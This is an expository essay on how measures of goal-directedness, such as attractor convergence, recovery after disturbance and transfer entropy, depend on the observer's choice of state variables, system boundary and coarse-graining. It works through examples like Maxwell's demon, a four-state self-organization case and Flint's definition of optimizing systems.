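# How Dynamical Measures of Goal-Directedness Depend on the Choice of State Variables and Coarse-Graining

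## Attractors, recovery and information flow as signs of a goal

Engineers, biologists and philosophers loosely call a system goal-directed when it tends to reach certain states and stay in them despite obstacles. The standard example is a room with a thermostat. If someone opens a window and the temperature drops, the heater comes on and eventually brings the room back to 20 degrees. People also describe target-seeking torpedoes, growing trees and, more recently, AI agents as goal-directed. Since the 1940s, researchers have tried to find ways to compute how goal-directed a system is from a record of how it changes over time.

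Many definitions of an agent start with what the agent believes and wants. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, sets out two main versions, both of which begin with a model of how the world works. One adds a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible course of events, and the other adds a probability distribution over the observations the agent would like to receive. But the same behaviour fits many pairings of a model with a goal. A man who carries an umbrella on a dry day may expect rain, or he may just like the umbrella. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) cites the extreme case of a reward of zero for everything, which fits whatever a system does because it makes all actions equally good.

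Measures that start from a utility function have the same problem. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss one by MacDermott and colleagues, which rates behaviour by how well it can be predicted by assuming it optimises a given utility function. The usual illustration is a mouse in a maze with cheese. Without the cheese, every path is equally good, so the measure cannot distinguish a searching mouse from an aimless one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, such as full observability and optimal behaviour, that are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

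There is a case for studying a system's dynamics before considering beliefs and desires. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful when it may be interpreted as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else in space or time. A target-seeking torpedo fits this definition, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement is not directed to a final condition. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague and narrowed the definition by requiring negative feedback, in which the object corrects its behaviour according to its remaining distance from the goal. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) restates the idea in terms of dynamical systems, treating a goal as a kind of attractor that requires no conscious intention.

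### Convergence

A system's state variables are the quantities whose values together define its state, and its state space is the set of all the states they allow. A rule takes each state to the next one. It must give a result for every state, as the notebook page *Dynamical Systems (Including Chaos)* explains, but it may give the same result for two different states. Applying the rule repeatedly produces a sequence of states called a trajectory.

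An attractor is a set of states that trajectories approach and stay in, and its basin of attraction is the larger set of starting states that lead to it. For example, if the states are the whole numbers from 0 to 7 and each step halves the number and drops any remainder, then 7 goes to 3, 3 to 1, 1 to 0, and 0 stays at 0. Every starting state reaches 0 within three steps, so the attractor is the single state 0 and its basin is all eight numbers.

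Many starting states and few end states is what the convergence family of measures looks for. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, measures the shrinkage with entropy, the average uncertainty about which state a system is in. For a variable X whose states x have probabilities p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Two equally likely states have an entropy of 1 bit. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47 bits, and certainty gives 0. If the halving rule starts from all eight numbers with equal probability, the entropy is 3 bits and falls to 2, 1 and then 0 over the next three steps.

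Samengo holds that falling entropy and goal-directed behaviour always occur together. This seems too broad, because a marble in a bowl also ends at the bottom from wherever one drops it, and few people would credit it with a goal. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* distinguishes stable systems from goal-directed ones by whether they do work. A stable system returns to equilibrium without doing any, while a goal-directed system must act to hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. Heylighen similarly requires his attractors to be far from equilibrium. The test is sensible, but nobody can apply it to marble positions or room temperatures alone, because the variables must include the energy supply.

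*Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) requires an individual that enters its goal state to stay in it forever. This is too strict for a cat whose goal is food, because it gets hungry again after eating. To keep food as the cat's goal, we have to widen the target from a single state to a range of states or a cycle that the cat repeats.

### Recovery

One can test for a goal by disturbing a system and checking whether it recovers, rather than waiting to see where it ends up. Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* bases its definition of optimization on this idea, and opens with a program that computes the square root of two. At each step, the program moves its estimate x slightly downhill on the function (x² − 2)², which is zero at the root. If someone overwrites the estimate halfway through, the program may need more or fewer steps but still arrives at 1.41421,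 whereas most programs would crash or print a wrong answer after such a change.

The essay counts every number the computer can represent as part of the basin, which is not quite right. The function has another minimum at −1.41421, and overwriting the estimate with −1 sends the program there. A very large number, such as 100, makes the steps overshoot until the estimate diverges. With x as the state variable, the program has not recovered from the change to −1. But if the observer records only x², then x and −x count as the same state, and the program has returned to 2, as before.

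Recovery also comes in degrees. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) studies self-maintaining patterns in Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life in which some patterns move around. It counts the frames a pattern takes to recover from a disturbance and measures how distorted its shape becomes on the way. Patterns that changed heading more took longer to recover and were more distorted. One type of disturbance tests only part of the basin, so a recovery score applies only to the disturbances that the experimenter tried. The score also depends on which states the system is supposed to maintain or recover. *A Matter of Time* (2026) bases this choice on survival and picks the states that keep the organization going.

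### Information flow

A torpedo that corrects its course needs a signal about where the target is. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that all purposeful behaviour requires such signals at some time. Information theory offers ways to measure them.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. Suppose a sensor reads "cold" or "warm" with equal probability, and a heater is in the matching state nine times in ten. Each has an entropy of 1 bit. The four joint states have probabilities 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, for an entropy of 1.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of mutual information.

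Conditional mutual information is the same quantity with a third variable already known:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z),

where H(X | Z) is the average uncertainty about X that remains when one knows Z. Let a thermostat switch two heaters on and off together, each state being equally likely. The heaters share 1 bit. Given the thermostat's state they share 0 bits, since either heater adds nothing to what one already knows. It can go the other way too. Two people set the two switches of a hallway lamp at random, and the lamp lights when the switches disagree. The switches share 0 bits, but once one knows whether the lamp is on, either switch gives away the other, and the conditional figure is 1 bit.

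Transfer entropy brings in time. It is the information that the present of one process gives about the next state of another, beyond what the second process's own past gives. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced it in 2000. With X′ for the next state of X, and only one step of past, the formula is

T(Y → X) = Σ p(x′, x, y) log₂ ( p(x′ | x, y) / p(x′ | x) ),

which, as *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) notes, is just the conditional mutual information I(X′; Y | X). It cannot be negative, because extra knowledge never raises average uncertainty; *Concentration of empirical entropy and transfer entropy for non-regular chains* (2026) gives that argument for pasts of any length.

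In another version of the sensor and heater example, the sensor's reading is a fresh coin flip every minute, and the heater matches the previous minute's reading nine times in ten. Knowing the sensor's present reading reduces the uncertainty about the heater's next state from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the transfer entropy from sensor to heater is 0.53 bits. The transfer entropy from heater to sensor is 0. The states of the sensor and heater at the same moment share no information.

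The reverse can also happen. Schreiber found a case in a simulated row of variables, each of which influences only the next one along. At a coupling strength of about 0.18, the row settled into a regular alternation in space and time. When each site is reduced to two states, one runs 0, 1, 0, 1 while its neighbour runs 1, 0, 1, 0. If both phases are equally likely, the state of one site determines the state of the other, and the mutual information is 1 bit. The transfer entropy is 0 even though the sites are coupled, because each site's present state already determines its next one, and its neighbour's state adds nothing to the prediction.

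Researchers measure information flow between the parts of a system, between its levels, and between the system and its environment, where it is used in measures of autonomy. *Evolutionary Transitions and Top-Down Causation* (2012), for example, measures the flow from a population's average to its members. Information flow is probably weaker evidence of a goal than recovery is, since a wall thermometer receives the same information about the room as a thermostat does but doesn't use it to control the temperature.

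Transfer entropy also depends on the resolution of the recording. In another of Schreiber's simulations, each variable could take any value between 0 and 1, but he recorded only whether it was above or below 0.5. At a coupling strength of 0.05, his fitted curve gives a transfer entropy of about 0.002 bits per step. Because the coupling is deterministic, the transfer entropy would grow without limit as the recording got finer. With noisy coupling, it would converge to a finite value that doesn't depend on how the range is divided, but real data can seldom be analyzed at a fine enough resolution to reach that value.

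### Grouping states

Recording only whether a value is above or below 0.5 is a coarse-graining, a map that sends many microstates to one macrostate. A microstate is a state in the finest description used, and a macrostate is a group of microstates treated as a single state. Dropping a variable is also a coarse-graining, since it merges all the states that differ only in that variable. *Optimal Kullback-Leibler Aggregation via Information Bottleneck* (2013) writes the map as a function g, which turns a process X into a new process g(X) with its own dynamics.

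A small example shows where the new dynamics come from. A token sits on one of four positions in a row, numbered 1 to 4. At each step it moves one place left or right with equal probability, but if the move would take it off the end, it stays where it is. This is a Markov chain, because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. Over time, the token spends a quarter of its steps at each position.

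Now group the positions into "left" (1 and 2) and "right" (3 and 4). To get the probability of moving from one group A to another group B, one averages over the microstates in A:

P(A → B) = Σ w(i) P(i → B),

where w(i) is the share of A's probability that sits at position i. From position 1 the token cannot reach the right half in one step. From position 2 it does so half the time. With equal shares the probability of crossing is 1/4, but if the token always starts at 1 it is 0 for the first step, and if it always starts at 2 it is 1/2. The grouped process has a memory, too. A token that has just crossed from right to left must be at position 2, so its chance of crossing straight back is 1/2.

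Grouping the same positions into "edge" (1 and 4) and "middle" (2 and 3) removes these complications, because the token moves from any position to each group with probability 1/2, whatever the shares. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) states the general condition, called lumpability, that all the microstates in a group must have the same total probability of moving to each group. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) illustrates it with a toy climate of sun, rain and snow, in which merging rain and snow into "bad weather" still gives a Markov chain.

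The grouping matters for scores as well. Ask how many bits the token's present state gives about its next state:

| Description | Entropy of the present state | Information about the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Four positions | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Left or right | 1 bit | 0.19 bits |
| Edge or middle | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Nothing about the token changes from one row to the next.

### Five choices and a question

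None of the measures above yields a number until someone has made five choices.

1. The variables. With temperature as the only variable, a room with an oil heater returns to its earlier state after someone opens the window. Add the oil left in the tank and it does not.
2. The grouping of their values, as with x and x², or left and right.
3. The system boundary, the line that decides which variables belong to the system and which to its environment. If the sensor is inside, its signal to the heater is traffic between parts. If it is outside, the same signal is an input from the environment.
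4. The timescale. An alternating variable looks constant to anyone who samples every second step. At the other extreme, every heated room falls apart in the end, and Flint's essay suggests setting a time limit for that reason.
5. The probability distribution over starting states. Start the halving rule at 6 every time and the entropy is zero from the outset, so it has no room to fall.

Together these choices make up a description. *My research agenda in agent foundations*, a research plan published online, asks how one could objectively measure whether, and how much, optimization is happening inside a system. The dependence on descriptions is an obvious obstacle. Suppose a machine carries out the halving rule and prints each remainder on a paper tape. The entropy of the number in the machine falls from 3 bits to 0, but the entropy of the number and the tape together stays at 3 bits, because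 the tape preserves what the halving loses. If the rule is instead "add 1, and go from 7 back to 0", the entropy of the number alone stays at 3 bits, this time because the machine works differently. Including the tape and changing the rule both remove the convergence and give the same score. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether a difference comes from the system or only from the description.

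## A sorted gas, a four-state system and a swarm whose entropy depends on the description

### The gas and the demon

In Maxwell's demon, a nineteenth-century thought experiment, a gas fills two chambers joined by a small hole, and a tiny being opens and closes a door over the hole. In Samengo's version, the chambers start at equal pressure, and the demon lets molecules pass from right to left but never back. Eventually all the gas is in the left chamber, wherever each molecule began. The gas has then reached a target by any convergence measure. Halving the space open to a molecule removes one bit of uncertainty about its position, so for a gas of 100 molecules the total uncertainty about position falls by 100 bits.

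To work the door, the demon has to observe each approaching molecule and store the result. The physicist Charles Bennett showed that it can do this without using energy, provided that its memory starts blank and has enough room. A molecule now on the left may have started on either side, and after the sorting only the memory records which. In the ideal case, the memory gains the 100 bits of entropy that the gas loses, and the entropy of the two together does not change. So the system converges if its boundary encloses only the gas, but not if it also encloses the demon.

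Samengo concludes that observers create purposeful agents by choosing which variables to include, and that such agents do not exist in themselves. For example, we see plants grow because we count what comes up in spring as the plant, but not the dirt it leaves on the ground in autumn. Samengo adds that some choices serve an observer better than others. If the demon stops working on weekends, assigning the gas a goal of shrinking gives poor predictions from Saturday on.

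The gas case alone doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Someone who leaves the memory out and someone who includes it agree that the gas's entropy falls by 100 bits, the memory's rises by 100 bits, and the total for the pair doesn't change. They disagree only about which of these numbers to use as the score.

### Why nothing attracts in a reversible system

The total is constant because the known laws of physics are reversible at the finest level, which means that two different microstates never lead to the same next one. A finite system therefore has no attractors.

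Let f be the rule that takes each microstate to the next, and let A be a set of microstates that trajectories never leave. Then f sends every member of A to a member of A. Because f is one-to-one, the members of A have as many different successors as A has members, so the successors fill A. Every member of A therefore has a predecessor inside A. If a microstate outside A moved into A, some member would have two predecessors, which a one-to-one rule forbids. So trajectories never enter A from outside, and its basin of attraction is A itself.

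The argument requires a finite system. Halving a real number is one-to-one, yet repeated halving brings every number closer to 0. Classical mechanics has infinitely many states but rules out such convergence, because the motion of an isolated system preserves volume in its state space, and one can compare volumes where the proof above counts members. *On the convergence of phase space distributions to microcanonical equilibrium* (Barkan, 2024) proves a counterpart for probabilities. Under such mechanics, the distance between any two probability distributions over microstates never changes, for a broad class of distance measures, so a distribution never gets closer to equilibrium. Its entropy is also constant. In the finite case, this is because a one-to-one rule only moves the probabilities around among the microstates, and entropy depends on the list of probabilities, not on which microstate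 has which.

Any convergence must then come from a coarser description. *From Three-Particle Dynamics to the Structural Origin of the Arrow of Time* (2025) proves that irreversible behaviour can arise from reversible laws only through a many-to-one map, and concludes that, under its assumptions, such a map is also sufficient. It is not sufficient in a finite system. For example, the rule "add 1, and go from 7 back to 0" has eight microstates. Recording only whether the number is even or odd merges them into two, but the record then alternates forever, which is still reversible.

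The proof also covers macrostates. A macrostate that trajectories never leave is a set of microstates that they never leave, so nothing enters it either. A coarse description can therefore show convergence in only two ways. The system may start only from some of its microstates, as it does when the demon's memory is blank, or trajectories may leave the target too rarely for anyone to notice. Díaz (2026), in *Combinatorial Approach to the Second Law*, puts a limit on how often trajectories leave. If the largest macrostate holds 99.9% of the microstates, at most 0.1% of all microstates are about to move to a smaller macrostate. A gas that has spread evenly through a box is in such a macrostate.

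### Swapping a bit with a blank one

Two bits are enough to reproduce the demon. Write the state as a pair, with the system's bit first and the memory bit second, and let each step swap them:

00 → 00, 01 → 10, 10 → 01, 11 → 11.

No two pairs have the same successor, so the rule is one-to-one. Suppose a coin flip sets the system's bit and the memory starts at 0. The pair is then 00 or 10, and after one step it is 00 or 01. An observer who records only the system's bit sees it go to 0 from both starting values, but the pair has lost no information, because the memory now holds the old value.

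The result depends entirely on how the memory starts.

| Memory bit at the start | System's bit, before and after | Pair, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 bit, then 0 | 1 bit, then 1 |
| 1 in one case out of ten | 1 bit, then 0.47 | 1.47 bits, then 1.47 |
| 0 or 1 with equal probability | 1 bit, then 1 | 2 bits, then 2 |

If the memory is random, the convergence disappears, even though the rule, the boundary and the variables are unchanged. If the system's bit also starts at 0, its entropy rises from 0 to 1.

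The trick also works only once, because a second swap with the same memory bit brings the old value back. Returning the system's bit to 0 after each of ten disturbances takes ten blank bits. Samengo concludes that, in general, a system can keep reaching its goal only if it takes in order and gets rid of disorder, which is a kind of metabolism even in nonliving systems. Animal cells, for example, take in glucose and give off carbon dioxide, water and heat. Computers have the same problem. The inputs to an AND operation can't be recovered from a result of 0, so Edward Fredkin's reversible circuits have extra input lines that start blank and end up full of what he called garbage. Erasing used memory also releases heat. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, derive a version of Landauer's principle, by which erasing a bit releases heat of at least the temperature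 times 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

In Ebtekar and Hutter's account, the demon first copies the system's state into its blank memory, then uses the copy to clear the original. The entropies for the two bits are as follows.

| | System's bit | Memory bit | Mutual information | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After copying | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
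| After clearing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An observer who starts recording after the copying sees the system's entropy fall from 1 bit to 0 while the memory's entropy stays at 1 bit. The only apparent offset is the mutual information between them, which also falls from 1 bit to 0. Daniel C, in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, counts reducing mutual information as one of three ways for an agent to lower the entropy of one part of the world without lowering the total. The agent can also absorb the entropy into its memory or release it into the environment as heat.

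An observer can find a goal by redrawing boundaries only if the system is already out of balance before anyone describes it. If every microstate of the whole system is equally likely at the start, a one-to-one rule keeps them all equally likely. Then no choice of boundary or grouping shows any change in entropy, and Samengo's observer finds no goal.

What produced the result is a separate question, since the gas does not sort itself. In the notebook page *Self-Organization* (1997), which he still updates, the statistician Cosma Shalizi measures organization by how much information one needs to predict a process, rather than by low entropy. A process self-organizes if this amount grows while its input from outside is constant or purely random. He reports that this leaves the problem of "exorcising demons", or distinguishing systems that organize themselves from those organized by something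 else, and that he has only a vague idea of how to proceed.

### Four states, three pairings

Grouping a system's states differently can also change the result, even with the whole system in view. Gershenson and Heylighen give an example in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* (2003). Their system has four microstates, a1, a2, b1 and b2, whose probabilities start at 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 and later become 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3.

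At the fine level, the entropy at the start is

2 × 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 2 × 0.4 × log₂(1/0.4) = 0.66 + 1.06 = 1.72 bits,

and the same sum for the later probabilities gives 1.97 bits. The system has become more disordered. Now merge a1 with a2 and b1 with b2. The two macrostates start at 0.5 each and end at 0.4 and 0.6, so their entropy falls. Pairing a1 with b1 and a2 with b2 gives 0.2 and 0.8 at the start and 0.5 each at the end, so the entropy rises. Gershenson and Heylighen stop there, but there is one more way to pair the states, and it shows no change at all.

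| Description | Entropy before | Entropy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four microstates | 1.72 | 1.97 | +0.25 |
| a1 with a2, b1 with b2 | 1 | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| a1 with b1, a2 with b2 | 0.72 | 1 | +0.28 |
| a1 with b2, a2 with b1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each label can be read as two variables, a letter and a number. With these probabilities the two are independent at both the start and the end, so the total entropy is the sum of their entropies, 1 + 0.72 at the start and 0.97 + 1 at the end. The letter becomes slightly more predictable and the number much less predictable. Gershenson and Heylighen identify self-organization with falling entropy, so an observer who records only letters sees self-organization, while one who records only numbers sees the opposite.

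A fall of 0.03 bits is small and could easily be noise in real data, but its size depends on the probabilities chosen for the example. If the letter starts random and the number fixed, and the two then trade places, the letter's entropy falls by a full bit and the number's rises by the same amount. This is the same as the earlier swap with a blank memory, where the number now serves as the memory.

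Their other example is a swarm of agents that start at rest, scattered all over a simulated space, and then move towards the centre while adjusting their speeds to avoid collisions. Their positions become more ordered and their velocities less ordered. Gershenson and Heylighen give no figures, but suppose that one agent starts at rest in any of 16 cells and ends in one of 4 central cells with any of 4 velocities, all equally likely and independent. The entropy of its position falls from 4 bits to 2, and the entropy of its velocity rises from 0 bits to 2.

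The swarm does not have to trade order in position for disorder in velocity. A simulation can discard information, so a programmer could make the agents brake when they arrive, which would leave both position and velocity ordered. The velocity entropy rises because of the rules the programmer chose, whereas in the reversible gas any entropy removed from one part of the description had to appear in another.

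### When entropy can fall

Gershenson and Heylighen also give a condition for entropy to be able to fall at all. Write the transition probabilities as a matrix with one row for each present state and one column for each next state. Every row sums to 1, because the system has to go somewhere. The columns need not. The sum of the column for state s,

F(s) = Σ P(r → s), taken over all states r,

measures how strongly the dynamics favours s, and they call it the fitness of s. A matrix whose columns all sum to 1 as well is doubly stochastic. Under such a matrix entropy never falls, whatever the starting distribution. Under any other matrix there is some start from which it does.

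If all n states start out equally likely, entropy is at its maximum, and after one step state s has probability F(s)/n. If any column sum differs from 1, these probabilities are uneven and entropy has fallen. If every column sums to 1, each new probability is a weighted average of the old ones. Averaging in this way cannot make a distribution more uneven, so entropy cannot fall. The halving rule on the numbers 0 to 7 has column sums of 2 for 0 to 3 and 0 for the rest, so it can lower entropy. The rule "add 1, and go from 7 back to 0" cannot, because all its column sums are 1.

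The condition holds for one description at a time, and passing it at the fine level guarantees nothing about a coarser one. The four-state system shows this nicely. Gershenson and Heylighen state only the probabilities before and after, but a simple rule connects them: a2 and b1 trade places with probability 2/3, and a1 and b2 trade places with probability 1/3. Every column of this matrix sums to 1, so the entropy over the four microstates can never fall. For the letters alone, the rule and the starting probabilities give

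P(a → a) = 0.4, P(a → b) = 0.6, P(b → a) = 0.4, P(b → b) = 0.6.

These columns sum to 0.8 and 1.2. The apparent preference for b comes from the unequal probabilities inside each group. If a1 and a2 had started out equally likely, and likewise b1 and b2, both columns would sum to 1 and there would be no apparent preference.

Groups of unequal size can produce an apparent preference even when the states within each group are equally likely. For example, the token that wanders at random over four positions in a row can be described by recording only whether it is at position 1 or somewhere else. If these two macrostates start out equally likely, with equal shares for positions 2, 3 and 4, the entropy of the macrostates falls from 1 bit to 0.92 after one step and approaches 0.81 in the long run. The entropy over the four positions rises from 1.79 bits to 1.92 and approaches 2. The token seems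 drawn to "somewhere else" only because that macrostate contains three of the four positions.

### What the observer contributes

Observations like these go back to the cyberneticists, who studied control and communication in machines and animals. W. Ross Ashby, who coined the term "self-organizing system", wrote in 1962 that much of the theory of organization would concern properties that are "not intrinsic to the thing but are relational between observer and thing". He also pointed out that almost any system counts as self-organizing if we call its attractor "organized".

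We can prove a similar result for a finite reversible system, which has no attractors. For each microstate, we can ask whether the system is in it and calculate the entropy of the yes-or-no answer. A one-to-one rule only moves probabilities from one microstate to another, so the sum of these entropies stays constant. If the system becomes more disordered as measured by one answer's entropy, it must become more ordered as measured by another's.

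Stafford Beer, another cyberneticist, used ice cream to argue that order depends on purpose, but the example is reported in two opposite versions. According to Gershenson and Heylighen, ice cream taken out of the freezer becomes disorganized as something meant to be icy, but physically more ordered as it reaches equilibrium with the room. In *Self-Organizing Systems* (2024), the preprint of a later review by Gershenson, the thawing ice cream becomes physically less organized because its entropy rises, but more organized as food because it gets closer to a pleasant temperature for eating. The two versions together may support Beer's point better than either would alone.

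In the finished review, *Self-organizing systems*, Gershenson (2025) gives what he calls a personal account. In the preprint, he repeats the four-state example and insists that self-organization is a way of describing systems, not a property they have. He asks when it is useful to call a system self-organizing, rather than whether it is. He finds the label useful for relating what happens at several scales, such as how people's interactions produce norms and how those norms then affect people. It adds nothing to a description of a population's average height. He leaves open whether it would be useful for large language models. He grants that self-organization is partly subjective and asks only that people agree on a shared description.

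That advice is sensible, but agreeing on a description doesn't make it right. The 2003 paper had gone a little further by suggesting the level at which the next state is easiest to predict. It also held that self-organization does not disappear without an observer, because the dynamics must contain something for the observer to pick out.

### An entropy without probabilities

Daniel C, whose post draws on work with Ebtekar, objects to making entropy depend on the observer. Entropy is supposed to measure how much work one can get out of a system. A demon with a half-full memory can sort only as many more molecules as its remaining memory can record, and this number doesn't change when an onlooker revises a probability. But the usual formula for entropy can't be evaluated until someone supplies the probabilities.

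The alternative is algorithmic entropy, which belongs to a single state. Write the state x as a string of bits, and let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints the string on some fixed computer. In the version that Ebtekar and Hutter take from Péter Gács,

S(x) = K(x) + log₂ π(x),

where x is a macrostate and π(x) is its size, meaning the volume of state space that it covers. If all the macrostates are the same size, only K(x) matters.

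Suppose one million-bit memory contains only zeros, a second contains the first million binary digits of the square root of two, and a third contains the results of a million coin flips. An observer who doesn't recognize the digits might assign the second and third memories a million bits of entropy each. But a short program can print the digits, so the second memory has low algorithmic entropy, and a machine could in principle clear it by running that program in reverse. The coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. Ebtekar and Hutter's own example is a robot that flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. The usual calculation gives about half a charge of available work, even though the battery is either full or empty.

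This does remove one choice from the description, the probability distribution over states. The system boundary is as important as ever, though. Let x be the state of the gas before the sorting. Ebtekar and Hutter write the demon's two steps as

(0, x) → (x, x) → (x, 0),

with the memory first. The shortest description of the pair has about the same length throughout, because a program that can print x once can print it twice. The gas on its own goes from K(x) to almost nothing. So the gas converges and the pair doesn't, just as before. Daniel C accepts this, and writes of optimization only as something that an agent does to part of the world.

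The choice of coarse-graining also remains. In the finest description, the dynamics is a one-to-one rule f. The next state can be computed from a program for x and a program for f, and x can be recovered from the next state by running f backwards. K can therefore change by no more than about the length of the program for f, which is negligible for any law that physicists could write down. Ebtekar and Hutter therefore need a coarse-graining for entropy to rise noticeably, and they assume one whose macrostates form a Markov chain.

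They show that such coarse-grainings can exist in a reversible world. Their example is a simplified multibaker map, which pairs a visible state with an endless row of hidden digits. Each step shifts the row by one place, and the digit that comes up determines where the visible state goes. The process is deterministic and reversible, but if the digits start out random and independent, the visible state by itself is a Markov chain. They say it is an open problem when a coarse-graining of a realistic system is even approximately Markovian.

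K also depends on the choice of computer, but its values on any two computers differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them. Ebtekar and Hutter allow a very generous 12 gigabytes for this program and still get a difference of less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin, which is negligible for a chamber full of gas. For a system with four states, where the dispute is over fractions of a bit, a difference of even one byte would be larger than the amounts in dispute. No one can compute K exactly, either. A program that prints x sets an upper limit, but there is no general way to prove that a particular string has no much shorter description.

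A system can also reach a target without lowering its algorithmic entropy. Suppose an agent overwrites a 1,000-bit memory with one particular random password. Every starting state converges to the same end state, and the memory's ordinary entropy falls from 1,000 bits to 0. The algorithmic entropy starts near 1,000 bits for almost every starting state and stays there, because the password has no short description. It drops only if one takes the agent's copy of the password as given, so the score again depends on what one counts as already known.

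The Markov condition does not settle the grouping for the wandering token. It rules out "left or right", whose next value depends on its history as well as its current value, but it allows both the four positions and "edge or middle", and it trivially allows putting all the positions into one group. Ebtekar and Hutter use different coarse-grainings for different systems. They describe a heat reservoir by a few measurable quantities such as energy and volume, most other systems by finely rounded positions and momenta, and a computer's memory by its stored bits. These choices are reasonable, but a person has to make them before the algorithmic entropy of any system has a value.

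## Recovery after a disturbance in satellites, billiards and padded state spaces

Testing for recovery seems to require less than calculating an entropy, because one only has to disturb the system and watch whether it comes back. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a set of target configurations from any state in a larger set, its basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way. The system must also be physically closed, so that it contains whatever moves it towards the targets. One of Flint's examples is a building crew sealed in a chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the crew rebuilds it the next day.

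Flint measures a system's robustness by how many dimensions one can disturb it along, and by how much, without destroying this tendency. A self-driving car may still reach its destination after someone moves it to another spot on the road, but not after someone alters the memory that holds its code.

The type of disturbance can change which of two systems ranks as more robust. Flint compares a ball in a valley with the same ball plus a robot built to get it to the bottom. If someone puts a barrier on the slope, only the robot can get the ball past it, so Flint ranks the pair as more robust. But Flint also notes that flipping a single bit in the robot's code may make it carry the ball to the top instead. The ball alone has no bit to flip, so an observer who tests with bit flips would rank it as more robust.

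A commenter on the essay called the condition about disturbances redundant, since a push that leaves a system inside its basin can't change where it ends up. This is correct for pushes that change a state variable. But if the state variables are the ball's position and velocity, the barrier changes the rule by which the ball moves, not its state. If the shape of the valley is also a state variable, the same barrier does change the state, and it takes the ball out of its basin.

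### A satellite, a billiard table and a bottle

Flint denies that a satellite is an optimizing system, because after a push it has a new orbit and no tendency to return to the old one. A push that adds one metre per second to a satellite 400 kilometres up raises the far side of its orbit by about 3.5 kilometres, and gravity alone never brings it back. (In a later passage, Flint gives a satellite as an example of a system that settles into a loop of target states. This seems to be a slip, since an orbit without drag or thrusters doesn't attract its neighbours.)

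In comments that a colleague posted under the essay, a researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory pointed out that whether a satellite counts as goal-directed depends on the target. Air drag slows a satellite in low orbit until it falls, so if the target is burnt wreckage on the ground, the satellite reaches it despite most pushes. The answer changes again if the satellite has thrusters that correct its orbit.

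| Target | Without thrusters | With thrusters |
|---|---|---|
| The original orbit | Does not recover | Recovers while the fuel lasts |
| Junk on the ground | Recovers | Does not recover until the fuel runs out |

Moving down a column changes only the target, while moving along a row changes the satellite itself. Flint's systems are closed, so a satellite with its thrusters outside the boundary has to fly without them. If the thrusters instead keep firing from outside the boundary, the recorded orbit recovers exactly as before, and the observer attributes the recovery to the environment.

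Flint also rules out billiard balls. If someone moves a ball while the balls are rolling, they come to rest in a different arrangement, so he concludes that the table has no dimension along which it recovers. The Johns Hopkins researcher reached the opposite verdict by treating friction as a disturbance from outside. Without friction or energy loss in collisions, each ball would keep moving until it dropped into a pocket, unless it entered a repeating path that missed the pockets.

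This stretches the definition, because friction is then a disturbance that stops the balls short of the pockets, and they never recover from it. The researcher replied that Flint requires a system only to tend towards its target, not to reach it, but then hardly any outcome could count against a proposed target.

A simpler way to change the verdict, without altering the table, is to use the balls' speeds rather than their positions as the state variables. Friction then brings every variable to zero, even if a ball is pushed along the way. Flint counts velocity as a dimension along which the ball in the valley recovers, so he should count it here too. Even with positions included, the target "all balls at rest" is a tiny fraction of the state space. If each of 15 balls can have any of ten speeds, only one in 10¹⁵ combinations of speeds belongs to it.

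Daniel Filan used the capped bottle as a counterexample to Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier definition of optimization as bringing about states that an agent prefers and that would be unlikely to arise spontaneously. A cap keeps water in a bottle, where the molecules have far fewer possible arrangements than in general, yet calling the cap an optimizer seems absurd. The cap isn't an optimizer on Flint's definition. He takes both the target and the basin to be the arrangements with all the water inside, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside doesn't return.

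The Johns Hopkins researcher redrew the basin to include water anywhere in a sealed room, and imagined a cap that lets molecules into the bottle but never out, so that all the water eventually ends up inside. Such a cap is again a Maxwell's demon and would need blank memory or a power supply. If it has either, the bottle fails Flint's test with the old basin but passes with the new one. With an ordinary cap, the bottle fails with both basins.

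Defining the basin as every state that leads to the target easily solves this problem, because the observer no longer chooses the basin's boundary. The special cap then passes and the ordinary one fails. But the size of the basin still depends on the size of the room. For a one-litre bottle in a room of 30 cubic metres, each molecule ends up in one thirty-thousandth of the space available to it, a reduction of about 15 bits. In a room twice as large, the reduction is about 16 bits.

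### Dummy bits

In the discussion under his essay, Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimization by the size of the target relative to the size of the basin. In bits, this is

score = log₂(size of basin / size of target).

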